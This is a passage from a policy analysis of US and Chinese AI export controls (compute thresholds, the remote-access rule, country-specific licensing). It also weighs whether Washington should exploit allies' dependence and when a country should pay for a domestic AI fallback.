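Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could import a small quantity without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The allowance came to

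26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s a year.

That would have been enough for a serious national project, since SK Telecom's consortium used at most 1,536 chips to train A.X K1. Above that level, the limits depended on the buyer. The table lists the main limits, taken from Globes and Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*.

| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
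| Any one buyer, small orders | About 1,700 a year without a licence |
| All other buyers in a middle-tier country | About 50,000 in the country's quota, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| Company with "national" approved status | Up to 320,000 over two years |
| Approved American cloud company | At most 25 per cent of its computing capacity in middle-tier countries, and 7 per cent in any one of them |

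These limits would have applied to some EU countries and not others. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have needed no licence in Spain, but in neighbouring Portugal it would have taken twice the country's basic quota unless the operator had obtained approved status. Cloud companies that wanted to build in the middle tier had to accept security measures and report to the US government. Globes expected Israeli firms to wait in a long queue for licences.

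BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would have presumed denial for most countries outside the 18 allies. The control extended to weights that a foreign company trained on American chips. If Mistral had trained a closed model of that size in France on Nvidia chips, US export law would have covered its weights. People abroad could still have used an American model over the internet, because doing so would not have given them the weights.

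BIS exempted models whose weights were already public. A developer that built a closed model on public weights was also exempt if its own training added no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, whichever was higher. Most mid-sized developers adapt other companies' models and would never have come near that limit.

BIS also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the largest open model, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a stronger one. Foreign developers could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing larger open models. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported the weights of any closed model trained with less.

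### Why a threshold of 10^26 operations misses frontier models

When BIS published the rule, it believed that no model yet met the threshold but that the most advanced ones soon might. Nearly two years later, many of the most advanced models still don't meet it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

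The threshold misses them because developers now get much more out of each operation. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, training became about 6^1.9, or 30 times, more efficient between January 2025 and December 2026. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations at the end of that period would match one that needed

5 × 10^25 × 30 = 1.5 × 10^27 operations

at the start. It would have the capability of a model 15 times over the threshold while using only half the compute that triggers the control. With Woodward and Rogoyski's slower figure of 2.8-fold a year, the equivalent is still about 3.5 × 10^26.

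To keep covering the same capability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 operations by December 2026. That is far below the estimate for Mistral Large 4 and just above the estimate for A.X K1. A control designed for a few American laboratories would therefore have started to reach ordinary national projects.

Officials would also have struggled to tell which models the rule covered, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. A threshold based on what a model can do, as measured by cyber tests, for example, would not go out of date in the same way. But a government would have to run the tests itself, and could do so only after the developer had trained the model.

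### Why BIS dropped the rule

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency cited the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation, and diplomatic tension with countries that the rule had given "second-tier" status.

Industry had objected from the start. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes an Nvidia vice-president who said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", and the head of a technology trade group who feared it would discourage other countries from using American technology. Nvidia stood to lose sales, so its opposition is weak evidence against the rule. The complaint about second-tier status was stronger, because Poland and Portugal are in NATO alongside Spain,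 and BIS had not accused either of letting chips through to China.

Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows how well the caps would have prevented diversion. But the small-order allowance was already a visible weakness because it applied to each buyer. A smuggler with ten front companies could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year without a licence if the suppliers didn't notice that the companies were connected.

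### The draft that Washington withdrew in March 2026

The Trump administration had said it would replace the rule. One draft, which it withdrew on 13 March 2026, would have based the requirements on the size of the order. The largest orders would have required investment in the United States and assurances from foreign governments.

Sorting orders by size makes some sense. A government worried about frontier training should care more about 100,000 chips in one building than about 500, whichever country they are in, and this approach doesn't require it to rank its allies. But the closest allies would lose the security that the tiers had offered them. A French company could have ordered as many chips as it could pay for under the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas a scheme based on order size would treat a French gigafactory like any other very large order, which could draw the French government into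 negotiations with Washington.

The investment condition could also have been expensive. If Washington had demanded a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar the buyer spent at home, which is roughly what the UAE agreed to, the buyer of a 100,000-chip cluster would have needed $6 billion to $10 billion instead of $3 billion to $5 billion. A Gulf state could afford that, but the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget is about $1.1 billion.

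A foreign government's assurances might help prevent diversion, for example if it promised to let inspectors count the chips. The condition about investing in American data centres was leverage, because such investment does not help anyone locate the exported chips. Buyers would also have had a reason to split large orders into smaller ones, unless BIS added up each company's purchases.

### The remote-access rule

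On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with narrower controls. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. ("Super Intelligence" is the term for AI in a recent executive order, and BIS now uses it throughout.)

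The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. That group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule targets arrangements like ByteDance's in Malaysia, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips that it would need a licence to buy.

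BIS set the limit at 12 million aggregate TPP, which is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

This is less than half of the 1,700 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. The chips Mistral used to train Large 4 have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so 300 of them reach it.

Under this limit, a Chinese developer could still fine-tune models and train fairly small ones, but could not train most flagship models. A cluster at the limit, running for three months at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what it took to train A.X K1. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would require more than 40 times as much computing power. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would be 47 times the limit even if they were only H100s.

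### What data centres have to check

Suppose a Swedish operator bought 2,000 H100s for European customers, and Moonshot now asks to rent 1,000 of them. The chips would stay in Sweden, and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. The operator would still need a licence, because 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million and BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Sweden. Moonshot couldn't avoid this requirement by renting 500 chips in Sweden and 500 in Norway if the two sites shared their work as one system. It also couldn't have a German company rent the chips and train a model for it, since A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that indirect access counts.

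An allied developer can trigger the rule just by selling a model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's explanation of indirect access includes customers "providing SI models to a D:5 company". If a Korean developer rents a large cluster and sells its finished model to a firm in Shanghai, the data centre's operator may need a licence, and might well tell the developer to choose between the cluster and the Chinese customer.

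Suppliers must get evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must tell recipients that they need permission for any later change to a prohibited use. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run.

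For an allied developer with no Chinese connections, most of this is paperwork. A developer with a large Chinese investor could have more trouble finding a data center operator that will rent to it, because turning the developer away is easier for the operator than explaining the developer's ownership to BIS.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could keep renting chips above the limit to choose videos for TikTok's users, as long as the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. It could not use those chips for a chatbot, because the exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

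### Different terms for Malaysia, the UAE and Israel

Besides the rule on data centres, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

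BIS decides each application on its merits. It considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government works with American enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). Malaysia can therefore improve its companies' chances by catching smugglers, which fits a control meant to prevent diversion. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, which could affect goods unrelated to AI.

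Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if their suppliers file monthly reports. Amazon can bring chips into Singapore on those terms, while a Singaporean company has to wait for BIS to approve a licence. The developers of SEA-LION, Singapore's national model, may find it quicker to rent from Amazon than to buy their own chips. A rule aimed at China would then leave an ally's developers more dependent on American cloud companies.

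The UAE had obtained better terms in July. BIS moved it into a group of trusted partners, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE still generally needs licences for advanced chips, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists exemptions for UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and its cloud business Core42 are exempt for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes that it will grant licences for everyone else in the UAE.

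The rules create difficulty for Israel's chip designers. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise. A factory also needs a licence to send such a chip to any country unless the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that companies headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption. A start-up in Tel Aviv could have finished chips waiting at TSMC in Taiwan for an American licence. BIS wants to watch designers in certain countries who use factories elsewhere, but Israel is not among the five countries it named as diversion risks.

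### Legal doubts and unclear limits

BIS may not have the authority to control rentals of computing power, for much the same reasons that lawyers doubted the June order against Anthropic. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. BIS regulates these services by treating a new use of controlled chips as a transfer. WilmerHale questions whether the law allows all of this, since BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

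BIS also maintains that an earlier rule already imposed part of this control, by requiring a licence when a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, some rentals that the industry treated as legal, possibly including ByteDance's, were illegal.

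Operators don't know exactly how to count towards the limit either. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule, finds it unclear whether BIS will count each customer separately or all of them together. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three Chinese companies, each company has 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have 14.2 million.

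The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could use those 7,000 chips to run its models for customers, but they would be much less useful for training a single large model, which needs fast connections between the chips.

When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the rule's control on closed weights, and no general licence requirement written for model weights has replaced it. The US government can still send letters to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic in June, but foreign customers can't read such a letter in advance to find out how the controls apply to them.

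### The first weeks

A licence requirement can work much like a ban until companies learn how BIS will decide their applications. Some suppliers stopped deliveries at once. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns banks that finance data centres that projects may run late, customer revenue may be lost and collateral may fall in value. Shipments already under way could continue under the old rules only if the supplier completed them by 21 December.

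Malaysia began tightening its own oversight shortly before BIS released the rule. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Such records should help BIS judge whether chips are still where their buyers said they would be, which may help Malaysian companies get licences.

On 1 December BIS issued guidance for operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit. They must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA. AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that applied the day after the guidance appeared would give BIS only 11 weeks to decide. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would lift.

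Chinese developers expect long delays. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that if Moonshot lost all access to those providers, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around mid-2027, the person said. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe, though operators there face the same limit. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which is already late, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

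These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the rule taking effect, and BIS may still grant some licences. Chinese developers could also train on domestic chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this, and that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign controls over time.

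The delays would also affect governments that rely on Chinese open-weight models. If each Kimi model is six months behind the frontier when it is released, a ministry that always uses the latest one would be up to 12 months behind with half-yearly releases and up to 18 months behind with yearly ones. Other Chinese developers could release newer models in the meantime, though Triolo says that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres. The same rule that makes it harder for Brazil and Indonesia to buy chips may therefore also leave them with weaker open models.

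### China's draft catalogue

China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They would apply to AI models that meet criteria for training compute, size or ranking, with easier terms for open-source models and hosted services. The controls are not binding until the government issues a final version, and the terms can change before then.

A compute test would miss efficient models, as the American one did. A size test has a similar problem, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. The Business Times reports that Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Size is also hard to interpret for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

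A test based on ranking keeps up with the frontier automatically. If a government controls the ten best models, it will still be controlling the ten best in five years, however little compute they take. But a model's control status can then change because a competitor released something better. A Chinese company negotiating to supply a model to a customer in Riyadh might not know whether it would need a licence by the time it signed. The choice of ranking would also matter a lot, since some leaderboards rely on users' votes and developers can train their models to do well on public tests.

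For now, the draft would probably have little effect on most dependent states. They use Chinese models by downloading the weights or calling a hosted service, and the draft is less strict about both. Its full requirements would apply mainly to deals in which a developer gives a closed model's weights to a foreign customer, for instance to run in a Gulf data centre. The draft is milder than the restrictions on open-weight models that Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

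Beijing could still tighten these easier terms for later models, though it would have to act before a developer published the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and an official review could fit into a pause like that. A country that uses Chinese open models as insurance against Washington has reason to watch for changes to this part of the catalogue.

### The four designs compared

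| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | US draft (withdrawn March 2026) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) | China's draft catalogue (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Withdrawn on 13 March 2026 | In force since 19 November 2026 | Published as a draft |
| What triggers control | Advanced chips sent to any country; closed weights above 10^26 operations | The size of a chip order | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for firms from China and other listed countries; any advanced chips for five named countries | A model's training compute, size or ranking |
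| Who is exempt or gets easier terms | 18 allies; buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year; published weights | Smaller orders | Recommender systems; US-headquartered recipients in the five countries; approved buyers in the UAE | Open-source models and hosted services |
| What it requires of allies and mid-sized states | Quotas, security agreements and approved status for countries outside the 18 | US investment and government assurances for the largest orders | Customer checks everywhere; licences and better enforcement in the five countries | Probably little for users of open or hosted models |
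| Main weaknesses | Offended allies outside the top tier; a fixed compute threshold misses efficient models | Investment does nothing to prevent diversion; buyers can split orders | Doubtful legal authority; unclear counting; disruption for Israeli chip designers | Size and compute go out of date; rankings are unpredictable; terms may tighten |

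## Should export controls exploit allies' dependence?

To get American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in data centres in the United States, a condition unrelated to keeping the chips out of China. It accepted because no other country could sell it equally good chips. Some American analysts want the government to use this kind of dependence more deliberately, while others think doing so would drive allies away.

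### The proposal

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sorts American thinking about AI exports into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. Under a strategy of control, the United States shares its best AI only with a small club of close allies. Under diffusion, it sells as widely as it can. Under leverage, it also sells, but uses the sales to extract concessions. Leverage appeals both to people who want international safety standards for AI and to foreign policy officials who want influence over swing states such as Saudi Arabia.

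Under the full proposal, a producer state keeps other countries dependent on its models or chips and makes their access conditional on security, safety or agreement with its policies. It might require guards and audits at a data centre, tests before a developer releases a new model, or the repeal of a tax on American technology companies. Few people openly defend the full proposal for close allies, though many defend parts of it.

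A control that only stops diversion doesn't need allies to depend on the United States. Suppose Sweden developed AI chips as good as Nvidia's and kept them out of China. A US government that worried only about diversion would lose nothing, but one that wanted leverage over Sweden would lose it, and would therefore have a reason to discourage the Swedish project from the start.

Actual policies mix these motives. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to balance control, the promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) predicts that hosted models will allow finer distinctions between countries. Close allies such as Japan and Britain would negotiate for better versions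 and shorter delays, while other countries would get weaker versions that Washington could withdraw at shorter notice.

### Where the power comes from

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how global networks give some states power over others. When a network runs through a few hubs, a state with authority over those hubs can gather information from them or deny its adversaries access. Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply the theory to AI, give its original terms for these powers, the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

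A hosted model can let a producer state both see how allies use it and cut off their access. Chips mainly offer the power to cut off access, since Nvidia doesn't normally see what its customers compute. Published weights offer neither. A producer state that wants leverage should therefore prefer its allies to use hosted models.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation*, work out how much a dominant country, or "hegemon", can demand. The other country can accept the demands and keep its access (the inside option) or refuse and lose it (the outside option). Let V_in be what the country's economy is worth to it with access, V_out what it is worth without, and c the cost of the concessions. The country accepts if

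V_in − c ≥ V_out,

so the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to V_in − V_out. It can widen that gap by making its own product better or by making the alternatives worse. It might subsidise its exports, for example, or require customers to use less of their own domestic technology.

In the model, the hegemon takes so much that the other country is no better off than if it had refused. If Washington bargained this hard, a better American AI model would not help France unless France's alternatives improved too. Real governments rarely go that far, but the model shows why an ally might pay for a fallback it never expects to use.

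When many countries do this separately, they can all end up worse off. Clayton and colleagues apply their model to payment systems, which are more useful the more people use them. Each country that leaves makes the shared system less attractive to the rest, so more countries leave, a cycle the researchers call a "fragmentation doom loop". The effect should be weaker in AI. A hospital in Lisbon loses nothing directly when a hospital in Madrid stops using Claude, although Anthropic has less money for its next model.

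A country doesn't have to leave completely to protect itself. In a later version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it gets close to controlling the whole supply of something. The standard model of substitution they use to measure power shows why. If one supplier has a share ω of a country's spending on AI, losing that supplier multiplies the effective cost of AI by

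(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily customers can switch between suppliers. With σ = 3, chosen here only as an illustration, the cost rises tenfold when the lost supplier had 99 per cent of the spending, 3.2-fold when it had 90 per cent, and 2.2-fold when it had 80. Moving the first tenth of its AI work elsewhere protects a country far more than moving the second. American leverage over models is therefore fragile, because allies can remove much of it cheaply, whereas chips have no comparable second supplier.

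The United States has been a target of this kind of coercion. On 29 September 2025 it extended its export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later China, which has a near-monopoly on some of the minerals needed to make chips, threatened to control any product in the world that contained Chinese rare earths. Washington suspended its new rule for a year. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which recounts these events, adds that the State Department launched Pax Silica two months after the threat to reduce "coercive dependencies". In March 2026 the department said it would seek $250 million for alternative supplies. China's threat worked, but it also led the United States to look for other suppliers. American officials should expect the same response from allies they threaten.

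### The case for using dependence

The institute, a Washington think tank close to President Trump, argues that the US government can use its market dominance to protect its economic and security interests. It would attach security rules to AI exports but doesn't recommend cutting allies off, and it criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for needlessly alienating countries such as Portugal. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to treat the AI exports programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Belfield takes a similar position on AI safety grounds and would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they regulated frontier training properly.

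The best argument for exploiting allies' dependence is that it can lead governments to do useful things that cost them money. Malaysia has little reason of its own to inspect data centres that bring it investment, but it has a strong one if its companies might otherwise lose access to chips. A developer might also skip an expensive safety test unless its chip supply depended on the result.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that chips won't remain a chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. That is a good reason not to plan on permanent leverage, but the reported delays at Moonshot suggest that the leverage still has some effect now. Chatham House would add identity checks for cloud customers and restrictions on large-scale use of models. Both would still rely on the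 companies that run the infrastructure, most of which are American or Chinese.

Supporters can also point out that providers of hosted models can see how those models are used. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no AI company would have had a record of it.

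But keeping allies dependent wouldn't have made those attackers any easier to see. Attackers choose their own models, and they can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the French government uses Claude. French dependence would mostly let Washington see French work, which is what makes European governments nervous.

Another argument is that dependence limits the number of frontier developers. Winter-Levy explains that supporters of control fear a race with three or four participants, in which each has less time to test its models. This is the weakest of the arguments as applied to allies. Their current projects are too far behind to affect the pace of the race much, so stopping them would achieve little. Threatening allies could also lead to more such projects, since fear of being cut off is one reason governments start them, according to CNAS.

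A stronger argument is that access to a hosted model is reversible. A fighter jet stays much the same once the buyer has it, as Chicago Policy Review notes, but the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. Washington can therefore share a model with an ally and restrict access later if sharing proves a mistake. Allies benefit too, because Washington might refuse to share a model like Mythos 5 if it could never withdraw access. Critics can answer that only the access is reversible, since an ally that has built a data centre and trained people to run it won't close it because Washington has changed its mind.

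### The case against

Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), he recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which led everyone else to conclude that it applied to them. Kerry thinks the June order against Anthropic, which also divided people by nationality, branded allies as adversaries in the same way.

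The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Supporters of leverage could reply that European governments evidently complained more than they switched, since American companies still dominate Europe's cloud market. That is a fair point about cloud services, but they are hard to leave, and a company that uses a hosted model can switch much more easily.

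*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that middle-ranking countries have options besides siding with Washington or Beijing. They could work together on chips, data centres and models that are good enough for most purposes, and gradually leave American control. They could also move to open models, which the AI Diffusion Rule left uncontrolled. Saudi Arabia was already hedging in 2024. It invested $400 million in Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, while the United States was restricting Saudi chip purchases, according to Winter-Levy.

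A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, described a similar attitude in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). He said governments will work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from this, so he isn't neutral. Chicago Policy Review argues that China would be a worse supplier for Europe to depend on, and that Europe lacks the cheap energy and large cloud companies to replace American AI soon. That limits how far allies can move away from American suppliers, but they can still do a good deal to protect themselves.

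Using leverage can also weaken an ally's cyber defences. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a country can lose access to the best models while attackers keep using open models or misusing closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. A CEPA essay says the June shutdown hurt defenders. The EU was slightly better placed than some, because in July it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos. But OpenAI is American too, so a broader order could have blocked access to both models.

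A producer could exempt national cyber agencies, hospitals and power companies from any cut-off, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. This would prevent much of the harm, but it would also reduce the producer's leverage over allies, because they could more easily ignore a threat that spared their most important services.

American companies would lose money as well. The America First Policy Institute reports that the United States accounted for 19 per cent of world demand for semiconductors in 2024, while American companies had half the market. Foreign customers therefore help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead. Threats alone may do little harm, but repeated cut-offs would damage the lead that gives Washington its leverage.

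Perhaps the most serious worry is that Washington won't limit its use of export controls to security. *From consumers to code* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, notes that the Trump administration had already used access to American consumers to win concessions on agricultural products. In July 2026, as the EU and the United States planned talks that would include frontier models, the European Commission's spokesman said that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation", apparently expecting someone to ask for changes to it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department could in principle have put Anthropic's models on its regular control list in June. Allies would have learned more about future decisions from a published listing than from a private letter.

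A Chicago Policy Review article accepts much of this criticism but would still let Washington withdraw access in emergencies. It says Washington should state what determines each ally's level of access, when it can restrict that access and how it will protect allies from a sudden loss. But in the theory of Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon always gains by demanding more, so allies would need a stronger guarantee than a promise.

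Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations of how soon AI will transform the balance of power. CSIS concedes that the harm from alienating allies might be acceptable if that transformation is only two or three years away. Leverage brings immediate benefits, while allies need years to build alternatives. Someone who expects the decisive period to last decades should give much more weight to how allies will respond.

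### When a fallback is worth buying

A simple calculation shows how a dependent state might respond. Imagine a country that gets nearly all its AI from American companies. For K dollars a year it can keep a fallback, consisting of a downloaded model, servers on its own territory and staff to run them. Let p be the chance that it loses American access in a given year, L the loss it would suffer without a fallback, and s the share of that loss the fallback would avoid. The fallback is worth buying if

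p × s × L > K, or equivalently p > K / (s × L).

Suppose L is $10 billion, s is 0.6 and K is $300 million. These figures are invented, though K is close to the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range for domestic infrastructure to run models. The country should buy if p is more than

$300 million ÷ (0.6 × $10 billion) = 5 per cent.

The $10 billion figure is for a year-long cut-off. If the loss is proportional to time, an 18-day shutdown like the one in June 2026 would cost about $490 million, and the fallback would save just under $300 million of that. The fallback would come close to paying for itself only if the country expected such a shutdown every year. The June shutdown did too little damage to justify a national fallback, but it matters because it made a longer cut-off seem more likely.

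How much p rises depends on what the country believed before. Suppose it trusted its supplier as much as if it had seen one cut-off in 40 years, so p was 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The table shows how p changes if the country adds each new year to that record.

| What happens next | Record | p | Does the country buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 40 years | 2.5% | No |
| A cut-off the next year | 2 in 41 years | 4.9% | No, but only just |
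| Another the year after | 3 in 42 years | 7.1% | Yes |
| Then 18 years without one | 3 in 60 years | 5.0% | Breaks even |

The producer can cut the country off once without consequence, but a second cut-off does damage that takes 18 years without another to undo. By then the country will have its own servers and staff. A real government wouldn't count cut-offs so mechanically, and it might react more strongly to one aimed at allies than to one aimed at an enemy.

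Supporters of leverage can object that a country doesn't need to fear a threat it can avoid by behaving well. To allow for this, write

p = r × f + a,

where r is the chance that the producer makes a demand the country would refuse, f is the chance that it then carries out its threat, and a is the chance of a cut-off that has nothing to do with the country's conduct. If r is 5 per cent, f is 40 per cent and a is 1 per cent, then p is 3 per cent and the country doesn't buy. If a rises to 4 per cent, p becomes 6 per cent and it does. The June shutdown raised a, because allies had received no demand they could have met. A producer that wants to keep its leverage therefore has good reason to publish its conditions and stick to them.

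A fallback also helps a country that never loses access. Without one, the imaginary country would accept demands costing up to $10 billion to avoid a year's cut-off, but a fallback would reduce its loss from the cut-off to $4 billion, so it could refuse any demand that cost more. A country that expects hard bargaining should therefore include in p the chance that the producer makes such a demand and gets its way.

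Open-weight models affect s, because a better model avoids more of the loss, and K, because a model that needs fewer chips costs less to keep ready.

| Situation | s | K | Country buys if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | $300 million | 5% |
| Open models improve | 0.8 | $300 million | 3.8% |
| They also become cheaper to run | 0.8 | $150 million | 1.9% |
| New open releases stop and the fallback ages | 0.3 | $300 million | 10% |
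| Chip controls double the cost of servers | 0.6 | $600 million | 10% |

If open models keep improving, many countries may buy a fallback even if Washington behaves perfectly, because a risk of 2 per cent a year is hard to rule out. By contrast, measures that slow Chinese releases or limit chip sales, whatever their purpose, make allies' alternatives worse and so increase American leverage.

### Other ways to design the controls

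A government that wants to stop diversion or limit dangerous capabilities has other tools, most of which don't require keeping allies dependent.

| Design | Main aim | How enforceable it is | Effect on dependence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use controls | Keep out barred users | Moderately; users can hide who owns them | Small | In force |
| Chip location checks | Stop smuggling | Good for chips, but blind to remote users | Small | A bill was before Congress in April |
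| Access guarantees with notice | Prevent sudden cut-offs | Weak without penalties | Makes dependence safer | Proposed |
| Joint licensing among allies | Share decisions and close gaps | Depends on every member | Gives allies a say | Proposed |
| Safety standards as a condition of supply | Limit dangerous capability | Strong while chips are scarce | Keeps it, on known terms | Proposed |
| Export promotion | Win customers and influence | Buyers join voluntarily | Increases it | 33 consortia chosen in November |
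| Pooled development | Share costs and capability | Depends on members' money | Reduces it if allies have control | Computing centres planned; joint frontier project only proposed |

End-use controls, such as November's remote-access rule, and location checks suit the aim of stopping diversion. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. One way to do this is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds can be at most

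300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away.

A chip that passes a location check can't be in China. To pass, it also needs a secret key that a smuggler can't copy to another machine. The America First Policy Institute wants the Commerce Department to consider these checks for chips it helps to export. They would detect a smuggled server, but ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would have passed every time, so location checks work best when combined with customer checks.

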